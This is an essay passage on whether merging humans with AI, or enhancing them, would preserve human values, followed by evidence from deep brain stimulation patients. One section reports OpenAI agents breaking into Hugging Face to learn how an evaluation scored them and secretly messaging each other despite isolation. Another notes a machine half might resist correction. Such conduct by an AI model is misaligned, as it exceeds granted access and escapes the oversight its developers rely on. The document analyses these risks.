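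This works only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems continue to need people. In the version of the model where people provide only repairs, selection favours no helpfulness if people's accuracy in identifying helpful systems is below a minimum, or if the systems' capacity for self-repair is above a maximum. Both conditions can also fail over time. AI systems may learn to repair themselves, and people may stop checking which systems help because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even when some helpfulness survives, Lo and Zhao find that it may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

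Their model treats people and AI systems as separate populations. In a hybrid, the machine half would depend even more closely on the human half, which should protect the human half at first. That protection would fade if the exocortex gradually took over the brain's work, as Sotala and Valpola imagine, because by then the human half would take more resources to maintain than the machine half. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single highest authority that could control the direction of evolution. Sotala doubts this would work, and the outcome would also depend heavily on the authority's own values.

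### What might hold values in place

The most reassuring general objection is that merging would leave the oldest parts of the brain alone. Sarma and Hay divide human values into values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the first, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Much of the machinery for these systems lies deep in the brain, below the cortex. An exocortex extends the cortex, so a hybrid would still fear danger and grieve when it lost someone.

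Sarma and Hay proposed designing an AI system that starts with mammalian values and learns the rest by watching people. This combination of mammalian values and artificial cognition also describes a hybrid quite well. They add that many conflicts over values may be conflicts over how to satisfy them. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, and both could be happy in a Thai restaurant. A hybrid with strange preferences might likewise have familiar reasons for them.

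The objection is valid, but the same paper shows its limits. If cognition and culture make up two of the three components, a great deal could change while the mammalian part stayed the same. Saints and murderers already share the same seven systems. The care system makes people look after someone, but it doesn't determine whether that includes strangers or ordinary humans. Fear also depends on what a person considers dangerous, and an exocortex would influence that judgement. Some researchers, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, dispute the seven systems themselves because they doubt that each emotion has its own circuit in the brain.

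As long as the older brain systems are intact and still strongly influence what a hybrid does, they make it unlikely to care about nothing a mammal would care about, such as by wanting only to calculate digits of pi. But gradual replacement would eventually reach those systems too.

Another objection is that minds tend to protect their goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with a goal will usually resist changes to it, because it would achieve less of its current goal if it later pursued a different one. People often reason in the same way. A mother would refuse an implant that would make her a genius if she knew it would also end her love for her children, and a hybrid with better foresight should be even better at refusing such changes.

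The tendency to protect one's current goals works against changes people can see coming, but most of the changes described above would be gradual or hidden. Someone who adjusts their mood slightly doesn't think of it as giving up their goals. People are also less consistent than Omohundro's ideal agent, and they regularly start habits that they know will change what they want. Once the hybrid's values had changed, the same tendency would lead it to defend the new values as firmly as the person would have defended the old ones. The machine half might also resist changes to its own objectives, including attempts by the human half to correct them.

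People have extended their minds with tools for thousands of years and are still recognisably human. Writing changed what they could remember, prove and organise, yet modern readers of the *Iliad*, which grew out of a tradition of spoken verse, easily understand why Achilles weeps for Patroclus. Warwick concedes that current technology has left morals mostly as they were, but replies that a transhuman's brain would itself be partly machine. That isn't enough on its own, because a process doesn't produce different values merely by happening inside the head.

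The record of past tools is strong evidence about loose hybrids and weaker evidence about tight ones. It also consists partly of people's judgments of themselves. Modern readers of the Iliad can easily understand Achilles' grief, but few can share its heroes' view that handing out captured women as prizes is a matter of a warrior's honour. Some of our values might seem just as strange to Homer's first listeners, and writing probably played some part in the change. But writing took thousands of years to reach most people. The machine half of a hybrid would constantly rank the person's options, which scrolls never did, and its maker could change the ranking overnight.

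## Whether merging could keep powerful minds human in their values

People who want to merge with AI can argue that a hybrid, even if it didn't keep its values perfectly, would be more likely to have human values than a powerful AI system with no human part. That system's values would have to come from its training, and nobody has a reliable way to check what it learned. A hybrid would start as a person who already loves particular people and dislikes cruelty, so the merger would only have to avoid destroying those values.

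### Starting with a person

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this approach augmentation. Its ninth chapter separates methods that limit what a powerful mind can do from methods that select what it wants. Builders might select an AI system's motives by writing its goals directly, by restricting it to modest ambitions, or by giving it a procedure for working out what it ought to value. To use augmentation, they would start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and raise its abilities through brain-computer interfaces, biological enhancement or computer copies of human brains. A company training a new AI system has no such mind to start with.

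As an argument for merging, augmentation needs five premises:

1. Human values are too complicated for anyone to write down, and training does not reliably put them into a machine.
2. Many people already have acceptable values.
3. A person's abilities can grow enormously without damaging those values.
4. The same values will still lead to acceptable choices when the person has far more power.
5. Augmented people will arrive early enough, and be capable enough, to matter in a world that also contains AI systems with no human part.

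Reward hacking is good evidence that training often fails to produce the behaviour it was meant to produce. A candidate for augmentation, unlike a new AI system, can have a long personal history. If she is fifty, her relatives, colleagues and neighbours can describe how she behaved when she was tired, frightened or sure that no one would find out. But they have only seen her with ordinary power, so her record is much weaker evidence of what she would do with a great deal of it.

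Bostrom himself had doubts about augmentation. Human motivation is an evolved patchwork that nobody understands well, and he saw no guarantee that it would survive a huge rise in intelligence. He thought an AI system with a clean mathematical design might be more transparent, because its builders could perhaps prove things about it. Companies haven't built AI that way. Large language models are closer to the patchwork, although researchers can copy one, inspect every number in it and run it again, which they can't do with a brain. Bostrom also noted that augmentation no longer applies if AI systems become superintelligent before people do.

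The debate was already under way by 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, published that year, surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. It groups merging with other ways of enhancing people to keep pace with machines. Sotala and Yampolskiy ask whether enhanced people would remain human and whether competition would change them further. They also point out that smarter people would find it easier to develop dangerous technology.

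### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea popular with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an effective merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He expected a world "still human" that "transcends our biological roots". He counts future machine intelligence as human because it will come out of human civilisation and much of it will work inside people. His argument is about where a mind's values come from, but those values could still change a great deal afterwards.

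In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), Elon Musk says Neuralink's long-term aim is to improve "symbiosis" between humans and AI through faster communication. For an AI that sends trillions of bits a second, he says, a conversation with a person would be "like talking to a tree". In September 2026, he told Chinese state television that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). His best case, in a quotation collected by organism.earth, is that "we effectively merge with AI". The AI would be a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which he associates with basic drives, and the cortex.

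In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because it would create "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he writes, humanity may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

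Members of the same species fight wars, though, and brothers sue each other over a will. Teams hold together when their members care about one another, and Altman doesn't explain how a merger would produce that care. In a reply, Hudson (2017) objected that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them."

Altman's merge might involve electrodes, or it might be as loose as everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet himself. These examples are awkward for someone who hopes that merging will protect human values, because in each of them the technology affects people at the expense of what they wanted.

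He has since described the change more gently. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar), and in May 2026 he posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and not "entities to replace them" (quoted in The Nation, 2026). Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the good outcome he describes would end the human species. Whether that would be a loss depends partly on whether what humans care about could outlast the species.

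Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a different case for merging, that people will need to fuse with machines faster to keep a collective grasp on the world. This claim is more modest than a promise to preserve values and easier to defend, since people who can't follow what AI systems are doing can't object to it.

### Merge Labs

Altman's interest in merging led him to co-found Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). His co-founders are Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, from another of his companies, and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

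In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the company's founders described a plan to reach many more neurons than existing implants do, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain and still distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across, but it detects neurons' activity only faintly. The founders hope to add proteins to the neurons that would make this activity easier to detect. Ultrasound can also change brain activity, so a later device might alter it as well as read it.

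They haven't said how the proteins would get into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, and notes that no existing therapy could spread widely enough and that a dose for one adult might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of the other technology does not yet exist in a form a medical device could use.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says it invested because people get more out of computers when they can express their intentions more directly. Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as AGI, because it would make the technology meaningful to people. Neither OpenAI nor the founders claim in these statements that merging would make AI safe, which was the main argument of the Altman essay that gave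 the company its name.

In its announcement, OpenAI says it expects fast interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The AI has to guess at whatever it can't read, and this matters for the user's values. Someone who notices a wrong word can correct it, as Casey Harrell does with his speech implant, but a wrong guess about what a person wants may be plausible enough for the person to adopt it.

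### A machine half with the wrong aims

Musk's claim that faster communication improves alignment is true when the problem is a misunderstanding. If an assistant books the wrong flight because its user forgot to mention a wedding, a faster link that conveyed more of what the user knew would help. But a system can also understand what people want and pursue something else. In that case, more bandwidth gives it more information about the person but no reason to care what they want.

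OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to work out how an evaluation scored them, which shows that the strongest models still have this problem. The attack ended on 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

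In the attack, a large group of capable agents pursued an aim that OpenAI, which built them, hadn't intended, and the company took a week to trace the attack to them. This isn't evidence that the agents secretly wished to harm people. But a person with one such system in an exocortex would have fewer tools than OpenAI had for detecting that it was pursuing an unintended aim.

A connection that can write to the brain also gives outsiders a way to tamper with it. Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a 2017 essay based partly on conversations with Musk, imagines a hacker who changes how someone votes. The victim would feel strongly about the candidate and might only occasionally wonder whether the feeling was their own. An unaligned machine half would already have the connection, so it wouldn't need to hack anything.

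Defenders of merging face a dilemma. If engineers can make an AI trustworthy enough to put inside someone's head, it would probably be trustworthy outside it too, so people could have a safe and powerful AI without surgery. If they can't, merging would leave the alignment problem unsolved and put an insufficiently trustworthy AI inside someone's brain.

The best way to keep a merged mind's values human is to add a machine part that has abilities but no aims. Extra memory might qualify, or artificial cortex that started out blank and learned only from its owner. This is also closest to what Bostrom meant by augmentation. It would give up much of the benefit of merging, since the machines that can now write programs and prove theorems got those abilities from the same kind of training that gives them preferences. Blank artificial cortex would have to learn everything at the pace of its owner's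 life, and it could still upset the balance between the brain's own systems.

### Keeping the slow half in charge

Even if the machine half were obedient, the person might not stay in charge of it for long. Suppose a job would take someone 100 hours, and a machine works 1,000 times faster. If the person insists on doing 1% of the job, the human part takes an hour and the machine needs about six minutes for the rest. A rival system with no human in it finishes the whole job in six minutes. With a human share h, the time in hours is

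T = 100h + 0.1(1 − h),

so a hybrid that wanted to stay within 10% of the rival's time could use its human half for only about 36 seconds. Anyone in a competitive business would be tempted to cut even that.

Musk's reply, which he gave to Lex Fridman, is that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system yet spends most of its effort trying to keep it happy. Humans might likewise be a "source of will" for machines much smarter than they are. The slow human part doesn't have to approve each step if it sets the goal, and in the example 36 seconds is plenty of time to do that.

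The comparison works better as an illustration than as evidence. The picture of a reptile brain with newer layers stacked on top is out of date, as Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen explain in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). The parts of a brain also evolved together and depend on one another, so the cortex has never been able to work without the rest. The machine half of a hybrid mind could keep working without the human half, unless someone designed it not to.

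Musk's main example also suggests how this kind of service could go wrong. He observed that people put enormous effort into sex that has nothing to do with having children. The cortex provides the pleasure without the purpose for which the pleasure evolved. A machine that worked to keep its human half happy could likewise supply the feeling of friendship or achievement without the friendship or achievement itself. When Fridman objected that people also want to relieve suffering in the world, Musk answered, "Not everybody does." A person's values include considered judgments, such as that suffering should be relieved, and keeping the limbic system content is a poor substitute for them.

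Musk now seems to expect less from human control. In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he doubted that humans could stay in command of a superintelligence and compared their future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reports that he put his hope for alignment in AI systems that seek the truth and are curious enough to find humans worth keeping. The same month, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described him as presenting the bootloader role, which he and Altman had both warned about, as a possible form of success. The commentator thezvi concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would settle for conscious and intelligent AIs whether or not humans survive. If so, Musk, the best-known supporter of merging,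 no longer treats it as the main way to keep human values in charge.

A hybrid could protect its human half by refusing to act without it, and a government could require this of everyone. The rule would remove the competitive pressure to act without the human half if all rivals obeyed it, including those with no human part. But a law that strict could also keep separate AI systems under human supervision, which would remove one of the main reasons to merge.

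### Which arrives first

Merging can protect human values against powerful AI only if it happens in time, and its supporters give conflicting timelines. In 2026, Musk predicted that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within five years, according to the article *Elon Musk* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Fortune reports that Altman said in July he had begun, for the first time in more than a decade, to think about what comes after superintelligent AI. Merge Labs, which he co-founded six months earlier, describes its work as taking "decades rather than years".

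In five years, Neuralink's device would have about 55,000 channels if the company kept to its plans, but only about 2,000 if progress continued at the rate of the previous two decades. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the number of fibres in the corpus callosum.

Forecasts about brain-computer interfaces have a poor record. Musk told Wait But Why in 2017 that people without disabilities could use the technology in 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027, but the trials still recruit patients. In 2024, he thought users might reach a million bits a second within five years. Neuralink claims a little over 10 bits a second today, so the rate would have to double about every two months until 2029. Musk concedes that present devices fall far short of the bandwidth he wants, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

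Existing implants change patients' lives. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that Harrell's implant lets him work full time. But journalists sometimes describe implants as more than they are. Vance writes in *The Merge* that AI is "fused right into" the brain of Noland Arbaugh, the first person with a Neuralink implant. Arbaugh's implant reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement, and he uses it to move a cursor.

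Musk's five years may be wrong too. Thezvi advises that a timeline from Musk "means nothing". But the objection doesn't depend on his date. AI agents that could break into another company's systems already existed in July 2026, while a deep link between a brain and an AI is still at the design stage. For merging to come first, AI development would have to slow down a great deal, or interface development would have to speed up far more than it ever has.

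The second might happen if AI systems did the research. OpenAI expects AI to accelerate Merge Labs' work in neuroscience and bioengineering, and a superintelligent system might solve in months what would take people decades. Clinical trials would still take time, because researchers would have to follow patients for years to learn whether an implant stays safe. More importantly, the powerful AI would exist before the merger, so people would have to trust it to design the device meant to protect them from it.

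Loose hybrids avoid the timing problem, since anyone can start using a language model today. But they offer the weakest protection, because the machine half is still a separate system with its own training.

### The first people to merge

If merging works and the first hybrids keep their values, what happens to everyone else will depend on those values. A few people who could out-think all their rivals might gain control of companies or governments before others had the same chance. This would be dangerous even if they weren't wicked, because decent people have gone to war over religion and how to divide land. Musk described the danger in 2017, when he told Wait But Why that "a small group of people" might "monopolize AI power".

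Shapiro told Core Memory that Merge Labs wants its technology to be safe and accessible enough for as many people as possible. Like Neuralink, the company will start with patients, who are not the people most likely to seize power. Musk plans to let paralysed people communicate faster than anyone else. But patients don't control the software in their implants. If a deep link made its users powerful, whoever could update its software would hold much of that power.

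A stronger reply is that the danger comes from AI and merging adds little to it. The owner of a superintelligent system could dominate everyone else without surgery. If millions of people had merged by then, they might be the only ones able to resist.

That seems mostly right, but bad values could be harder to reverse in a hybrid than in a machine, even if they were less likely. A company can retrain or delete an AI model that behaves badly, at least while it still controls the model. Nobody may do that to a person, and few people would want to live in a country that allowed it. A hybrid whose values had slowly gone bad would have a citizen's rights, legal representation and perhaps a great deal of money.

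Widespread merging would also put pressure on people who refused it. Someone who turned down an implant to protect their values might keep those values but lose any influence over events, much as people who refuse to own a phone now struggle to do some jobs.

### Biological enhancement

Some people who fear AI want to make humans more intelligent without merging them with it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. They see enhancing human intelligence as one of the more promising next steps, because much smarter researchers might solve alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) compares the options, which include editing genes in adult brains, transplanting neural tissue and linking brains with electronics. He puts most of his hope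 in reproductive genetics.

Preferring biological enhancement to merging makes sense if AI is the main danger. Merging requires a powerful AI, so it gives people a reason to keep building one. Biological enhancement can go ahead during a halt in AI development. It also puts no trained system inside anyone's head, and the people it produces would grow up in families, with ordinary bodies.

The most familiar method is embryo selection, in which a couple having fertility treatment choose among several embryos by a genetic score. The expected gain is

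gain = m × s × r,

where m is how far the best of the embryos lies above the average, in standard deviations, s is the spread of genetic potential among the couple's embryos, and r is the accuracy of the score. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), took s to be 7.5 IQ points. With ten embryos, m is 1.54, so a perfectly accurate score would give a gain of about 11.5 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain from the scores then available at about 2.5 points in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019).

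Neither figure comes close to a superintelligent mind, or even to a reliable supply of geniuses. That would take many rounds of selection or very extensive gene editing, which nobody can yet do safely in people.

The worries about changed values apply here too, but more to large enhancements than to small ones. Genes that affect intelligence often affect other traits. If intelligence and warmth had a genetic correlation of −0.1 (a made-up figure), raising the genetic score for intelligence by one standard deviation would lower the score for warmth by a tenth of one, and no one would notice. Raising it by eight would lower the score for warmth by 0.8 standard deviations, which would be noticeable across a whole generation. Adding up the effects of individual genes may also give wrong predictions so far outside the normal range, where no one has observed how the genes combine. Yudkowsky's own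 law about simple enhancements is a reason to expect such side effects.

Parents could avoid this loss by also selecting for warmth. But they would then be choosing their children's temperament, and a government that offered to help might prefer to select for obedience.

Very intelligent people, like hybrids, would face choices for which nobody's values have been tested. But they would have more in common with their neighbours than hybrids would, and competition would change them more slowly. No machine's objectives would mix with theirs, which removes the most direct route to alien values. For values alone, modest biological enhancement looks safer than a deep merger with a trained AI.

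Musk rejected genetics in 2017 because it was "just too slow". A human takes twenty years to grow up, and he didn't think there was that much time. An embryo selected in 2027 would reach twenty in the late 2040s. If Neuralink kept to its plans, it would produce a link as large as the corpus callosum only a few years sooner. At past rates of progress, the link would come much later. Merge Labs may need gene therapy to get its proteins into neurons, so its users might have to change their biology before they could merge.

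## What brain implants have done to patients' wishes and sense of self

Surgeons have implanted brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people, and a few of these patients began to want things they had never wanted before. Their cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of how a machine in the brain can change a person's wishes.

### Constant and closed-loop stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone, which typically sends more than 100 electrical pulses a second. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders. In Parkinson's disease, the most common target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps regulate movement. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*,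 point out that patients have less control over this treatment than over most others. Patients can stop taking a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but they largely depend on a doctor to adjust the stimulator.

Most of these devices are open-loop, which means they deliver the same pulses whatever the brain is doing. A closed-loop device records brain activity and adjusts its stimulation in response. In Parkinson's disease, for example, it can raise the current when it detects a rhythm associated with slow movement and lower it when the rhythm weakens. Engineers and doctors choose the target, and the device adjusts stimulation to reach it without input from the patient.

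*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* gives three reasons to expect psychological effects. The brain's circuits for movement run next to circuits for emotion and thought, so stimulation meant for one can affect the others. Having a machine in their head may also change how patients see themselves. Finally, patients whose symptoms improve may go back to work or stop needing a carer, which can change them even if the stimulation doesn't directly affect the circuits for emotion.

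### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient called Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He hoarded things, constantly sought reassurance, and scored 33 out of 40 on the standard scale of severity. In December 2006, surgeons put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and pleasure. His anxiety and obsessions declined within six weeks. After six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score had fallen to 8. He felt calm and confident and started to call himself "Mr. B. II".

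Around that time, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never cared much about music, and his taste for Dutch songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones had stayed the same for decades. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else. He paced the room feeling like the hero of a film, and years later he still hadn't tired of the songs. But whenever the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

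The case is hard to dismiss because his old taste came back when the battery ran out. A man of 60 might well discover a new singer after recovering from a long illness, but that alone wouldn't explain why the change reversed. The evidence would be stronger if doctors had switched the stimulators off without telling him and recorded what he played.

Mantione and colleagues reject the idea that Cash's music was a new obsession, because Mr. B. enjoyed it, felt no anxiety before listening and didn't mind if he couldn't listen. They take more seriously the possibility that stimulation made him confident and that the music suited his new image of himself. If so, stimulation changed his taste indirectly, and the change could still have disappeared whenever his confidence did.

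Either way, the pulses changed how his brain responded to things but contained no information about country music. Chance determined what was on the radio. An exocortex could likewise change what someone loves without containing any representation of it, so engineers who searched the machine half for the new preference would not find it.

### A choice between mania and disability

The best-known Dutch case ended much worse. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and others, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose subthalamic nucleus had been implanted with electrodes three years earlier. Stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgment returned, but he could no longer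 move well enough to leave his bed.

The man's doctors could find no setting that relieved his disability without causing mania. According to the later account by Leentjens and colleagues, the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease progressed. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or in a psychiatric ward with acceptable movement and mania. His doctors considered him competent to decide only when the stimulation was off. In that state he chose stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

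The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that the patient might have chosen this because he felt more authentic with the stimulator on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, published in September 2026, calls this reading speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than anything he said. He may simply have preferred being able to move. If so, he accepted the mania so that he could move, without approving of what he wanted while manic. Whether his clear-headed self had the right to decide for his manic self is a separate question that can't be settled by the medical facts.

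Mania is a familiar human illness, so the case isn't evidence that implants produce alien values, but it does show that one setting can control both an ability and a person's judgment. A hybrid might face the same problem if the coupling that gave it a valuable ability also distorted what it wanted. By the time anyone noticed, the person might be unwilling to turn the coupling down and lose the ability.

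### Living with a seizure warning

An implant can also change how people see themselves without stimulating the brain. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed people with epilepsy who had tried a device that predicted their seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and an algorithm fitted to each patient detected patterns that tended to come before a seizure. A handheld unit then warned the patient with lights and sounds, and the patient decided how to respond, for example by taking medication or getting somewhere safe.

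Surgeons in Australia implanted the device in 15 people, six of whom agreed to be interviewed. Five spoke to the researchers for about an hour each, and one answered by email. The interviews were open-ended, and the researchers grouped the answers by theme. Four of the six said that the device gave them more confidence or control, and one of these four could play cricket again. Of the other two, Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

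Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy. She said the device was "like an alien at first", but she got used to it until "it became me". She could bake and shower safely, slept better and made decisions without worrying about what might happen. "With this device I found myself", she said. She also said nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities.

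Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Her seizures began when she was 16, but she mostly pretended they didn't exist and didn't think of herself as an epileptic. The device was "always beeping and always red". Before the implant, she had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time, and she became depressed again.

Much of the difference seems to come from how the two women already saw their illness. Patient 6 regarded hers as an enemy, and the warnings gave her a way to fight it. Patient 3 didn't see her illness as part of who she was, but the warnings kept reminding her of it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore suggest preparing patients for changes in self-image, and say that researchers might be justified in leaving people like Patient 3 out of early trials. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is, and patients' own accounts can't establish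 what caused the changes or whether someone who felt more capable really was.

Patient 6 probably comes closest to describing what merging with a machine might feel like, yet her device only gave her information that she could see and hear. Feeling that a machine is part of oneself is therefore poor evidence of how tightly the two are coupled. It is also poor evidence of whether a person's values have changed, because Patient 6 mostly described the freedom to do things that epilepsy had prevented.

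### How common the changes are

Frederic Gilbert, who led the interviews, also co-wrote the best-known criticism of the claim that stimulation changes personality. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed the literature on deep brain stimulation (DBS) and found few studies with original data and far more ethical discussions of what personality changes would mean. Much of the debate repeatedly cited the same few striking patients. Exaggerated fears could lead someone to refuse an operation that would help them.

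Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) agree that the review raised important questions. Their reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality: Deflating, but not Bursting, the Bubble*, discusses how to match ethical claims to the available evidence. That evidence is still thin. Of the 77 publications included in a 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 are opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten are interview studies, and only two report original quantitative data.

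Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, gave a personality questionnaire to 23 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, 23 who took only medication and 23 healthy people. Both groups of patients scored lower than the healthy people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, which suggests that the disease or its drugs affect these traits. The two patient groups differed from each other only on extraversion. Patients with stimulators averaged 23.0 points and those on medication alone averaged 27.6, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations.

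That is a large difference, although the researchers describe the two groups' personalities as comparable in the paper's discussion. But it may have little to do with stimulation. The patients with stimulators had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with about nine for the others, and had more symptoms of depression. The researchers tested everyone only once, so they couldn't tell whether the less outgoing patients had been that way before surgery.

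Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked patients and a close relative of each to look back and judge how the patient had changed. Seventeen patients had brain stimulators, and the other 15 had a pump that delivers a Parkinson's drug into the intestine. In the stimulator group, 12 of 17 patients (71%) said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of 17 relatives (82%) said the patient had become more neurotic, meaning more anxious and emotionally unstable.

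These rates are less dramatic than they look. People rated each of 44 characteristics as increased, decreased or unchanged, and the researchers counted a trait as changed unless the increases and decreases for it exactly cancelled out. Eight of the characteristics measure neuroticism. Someone who rated those eight at random, with a 10% chance of "increased" and a 10% chance of "decreased" on each, would appear to have changed about two-thirds of the time. But random changes would go in both directions equally often, so chance is a poor explanation for 14 of 17 relatives reporting an increase.

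It is harder to show that the electrodes caused these personality changes. Among relatives of patients with pumps, 11 of 15 (73%) also reported that the patient had become more neurotic. The disease gets worse over time, and the drugs for it can cause compulsive gambling and hypersexuality. Doctors usually reduce these drugs after implanting a stimulator, which might make a patient less outgoing even if the current had no effect on personality.

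The most interesting result for hybrid minds is that patients with stimulators and their relatives disagreed about changes in the patients' agreeableness, which includes kindness and trust in others. Eight of the 17 patients thought theirs had increased, while seven of the 17 relatives thought it had decreased. There was no similar difference among the patients with pumps. The relatives may have judged harshly because they were tired from years of caring for someone. But if they were right, some patients became less agreeable while believing the opposite. People who had known a hybrid before it became one would then need to check its report that its values were intact.

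Surveys of broad traits can also miss changes in the specific things a person cares about. Mr. B. could have given identical answers about how outgoing or anxious he was before and after he discovered Johnny Cash. An average score might not show it either if someone stopped caring about one friend or moral principle.

In interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and caregivers describe people who became more impulsive, selfish, withdrawn or emotional after surgery. One caregiver says her relative now cries at films, which he had hardly done before. Some of these changes faded within months, others lasted, and some exaggerated traits that had developed during the illness. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a 2024 review, lists mania, depression and hypersexuality among the most common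 psychiatric problems. It also cites studies in which patients became less impulsive, so stimulating the same target doesn't change everyone in the same direction.

Psychiatric treatment is often meant to change what people think and want. According to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, suppressing obsessive thoughts can let patients behave more as they want to. Many patients with severe depression hope that stimulation will bring back the person they were before they fell ill. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* cautions that a full return is unlikely after years or decades of illness. A high rate of personality change among such patients could therefore mean that the treatment is working, and it would be a bad estimate of how often an implant would change a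 healthy person.

### Whose words come out of a speech implant

Speech implants leave a patient's wishes alone but may influence how the patient expresses them. Casey Harrell's device uses a language model to help turn brain signals into sentences. Systems of this kind generally combine two estimates:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words).

The first term on the right is how well the brain signals fit a candidate sentence, and the second is how likely that sentence is in ordinary language. Suppose a man tries to say "My sister is cruel". The signals fit this sentence three times as well as "My sister is cool", but the language model rates "cool" as ten times more likely, so the system favours "cool" by 10 to 3. If clearer signals fitted "cruel" 100 times as well, "cruel" would win by 10 to 1. Better recordings therefore give the speaker more control over the result, while noisy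 recordings tend to make the system replace unusual remarks with common ones.

The man knows what he was trying to say, so there is at least a right answer here. He can reject "cool" if he notices it and has the energy to try again. Spelling gives a user more chances to overrule the language model's guess, since each letter adds evidence about the intended word. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* describes a spelling system for a person with severe limb and vocal paralysis.

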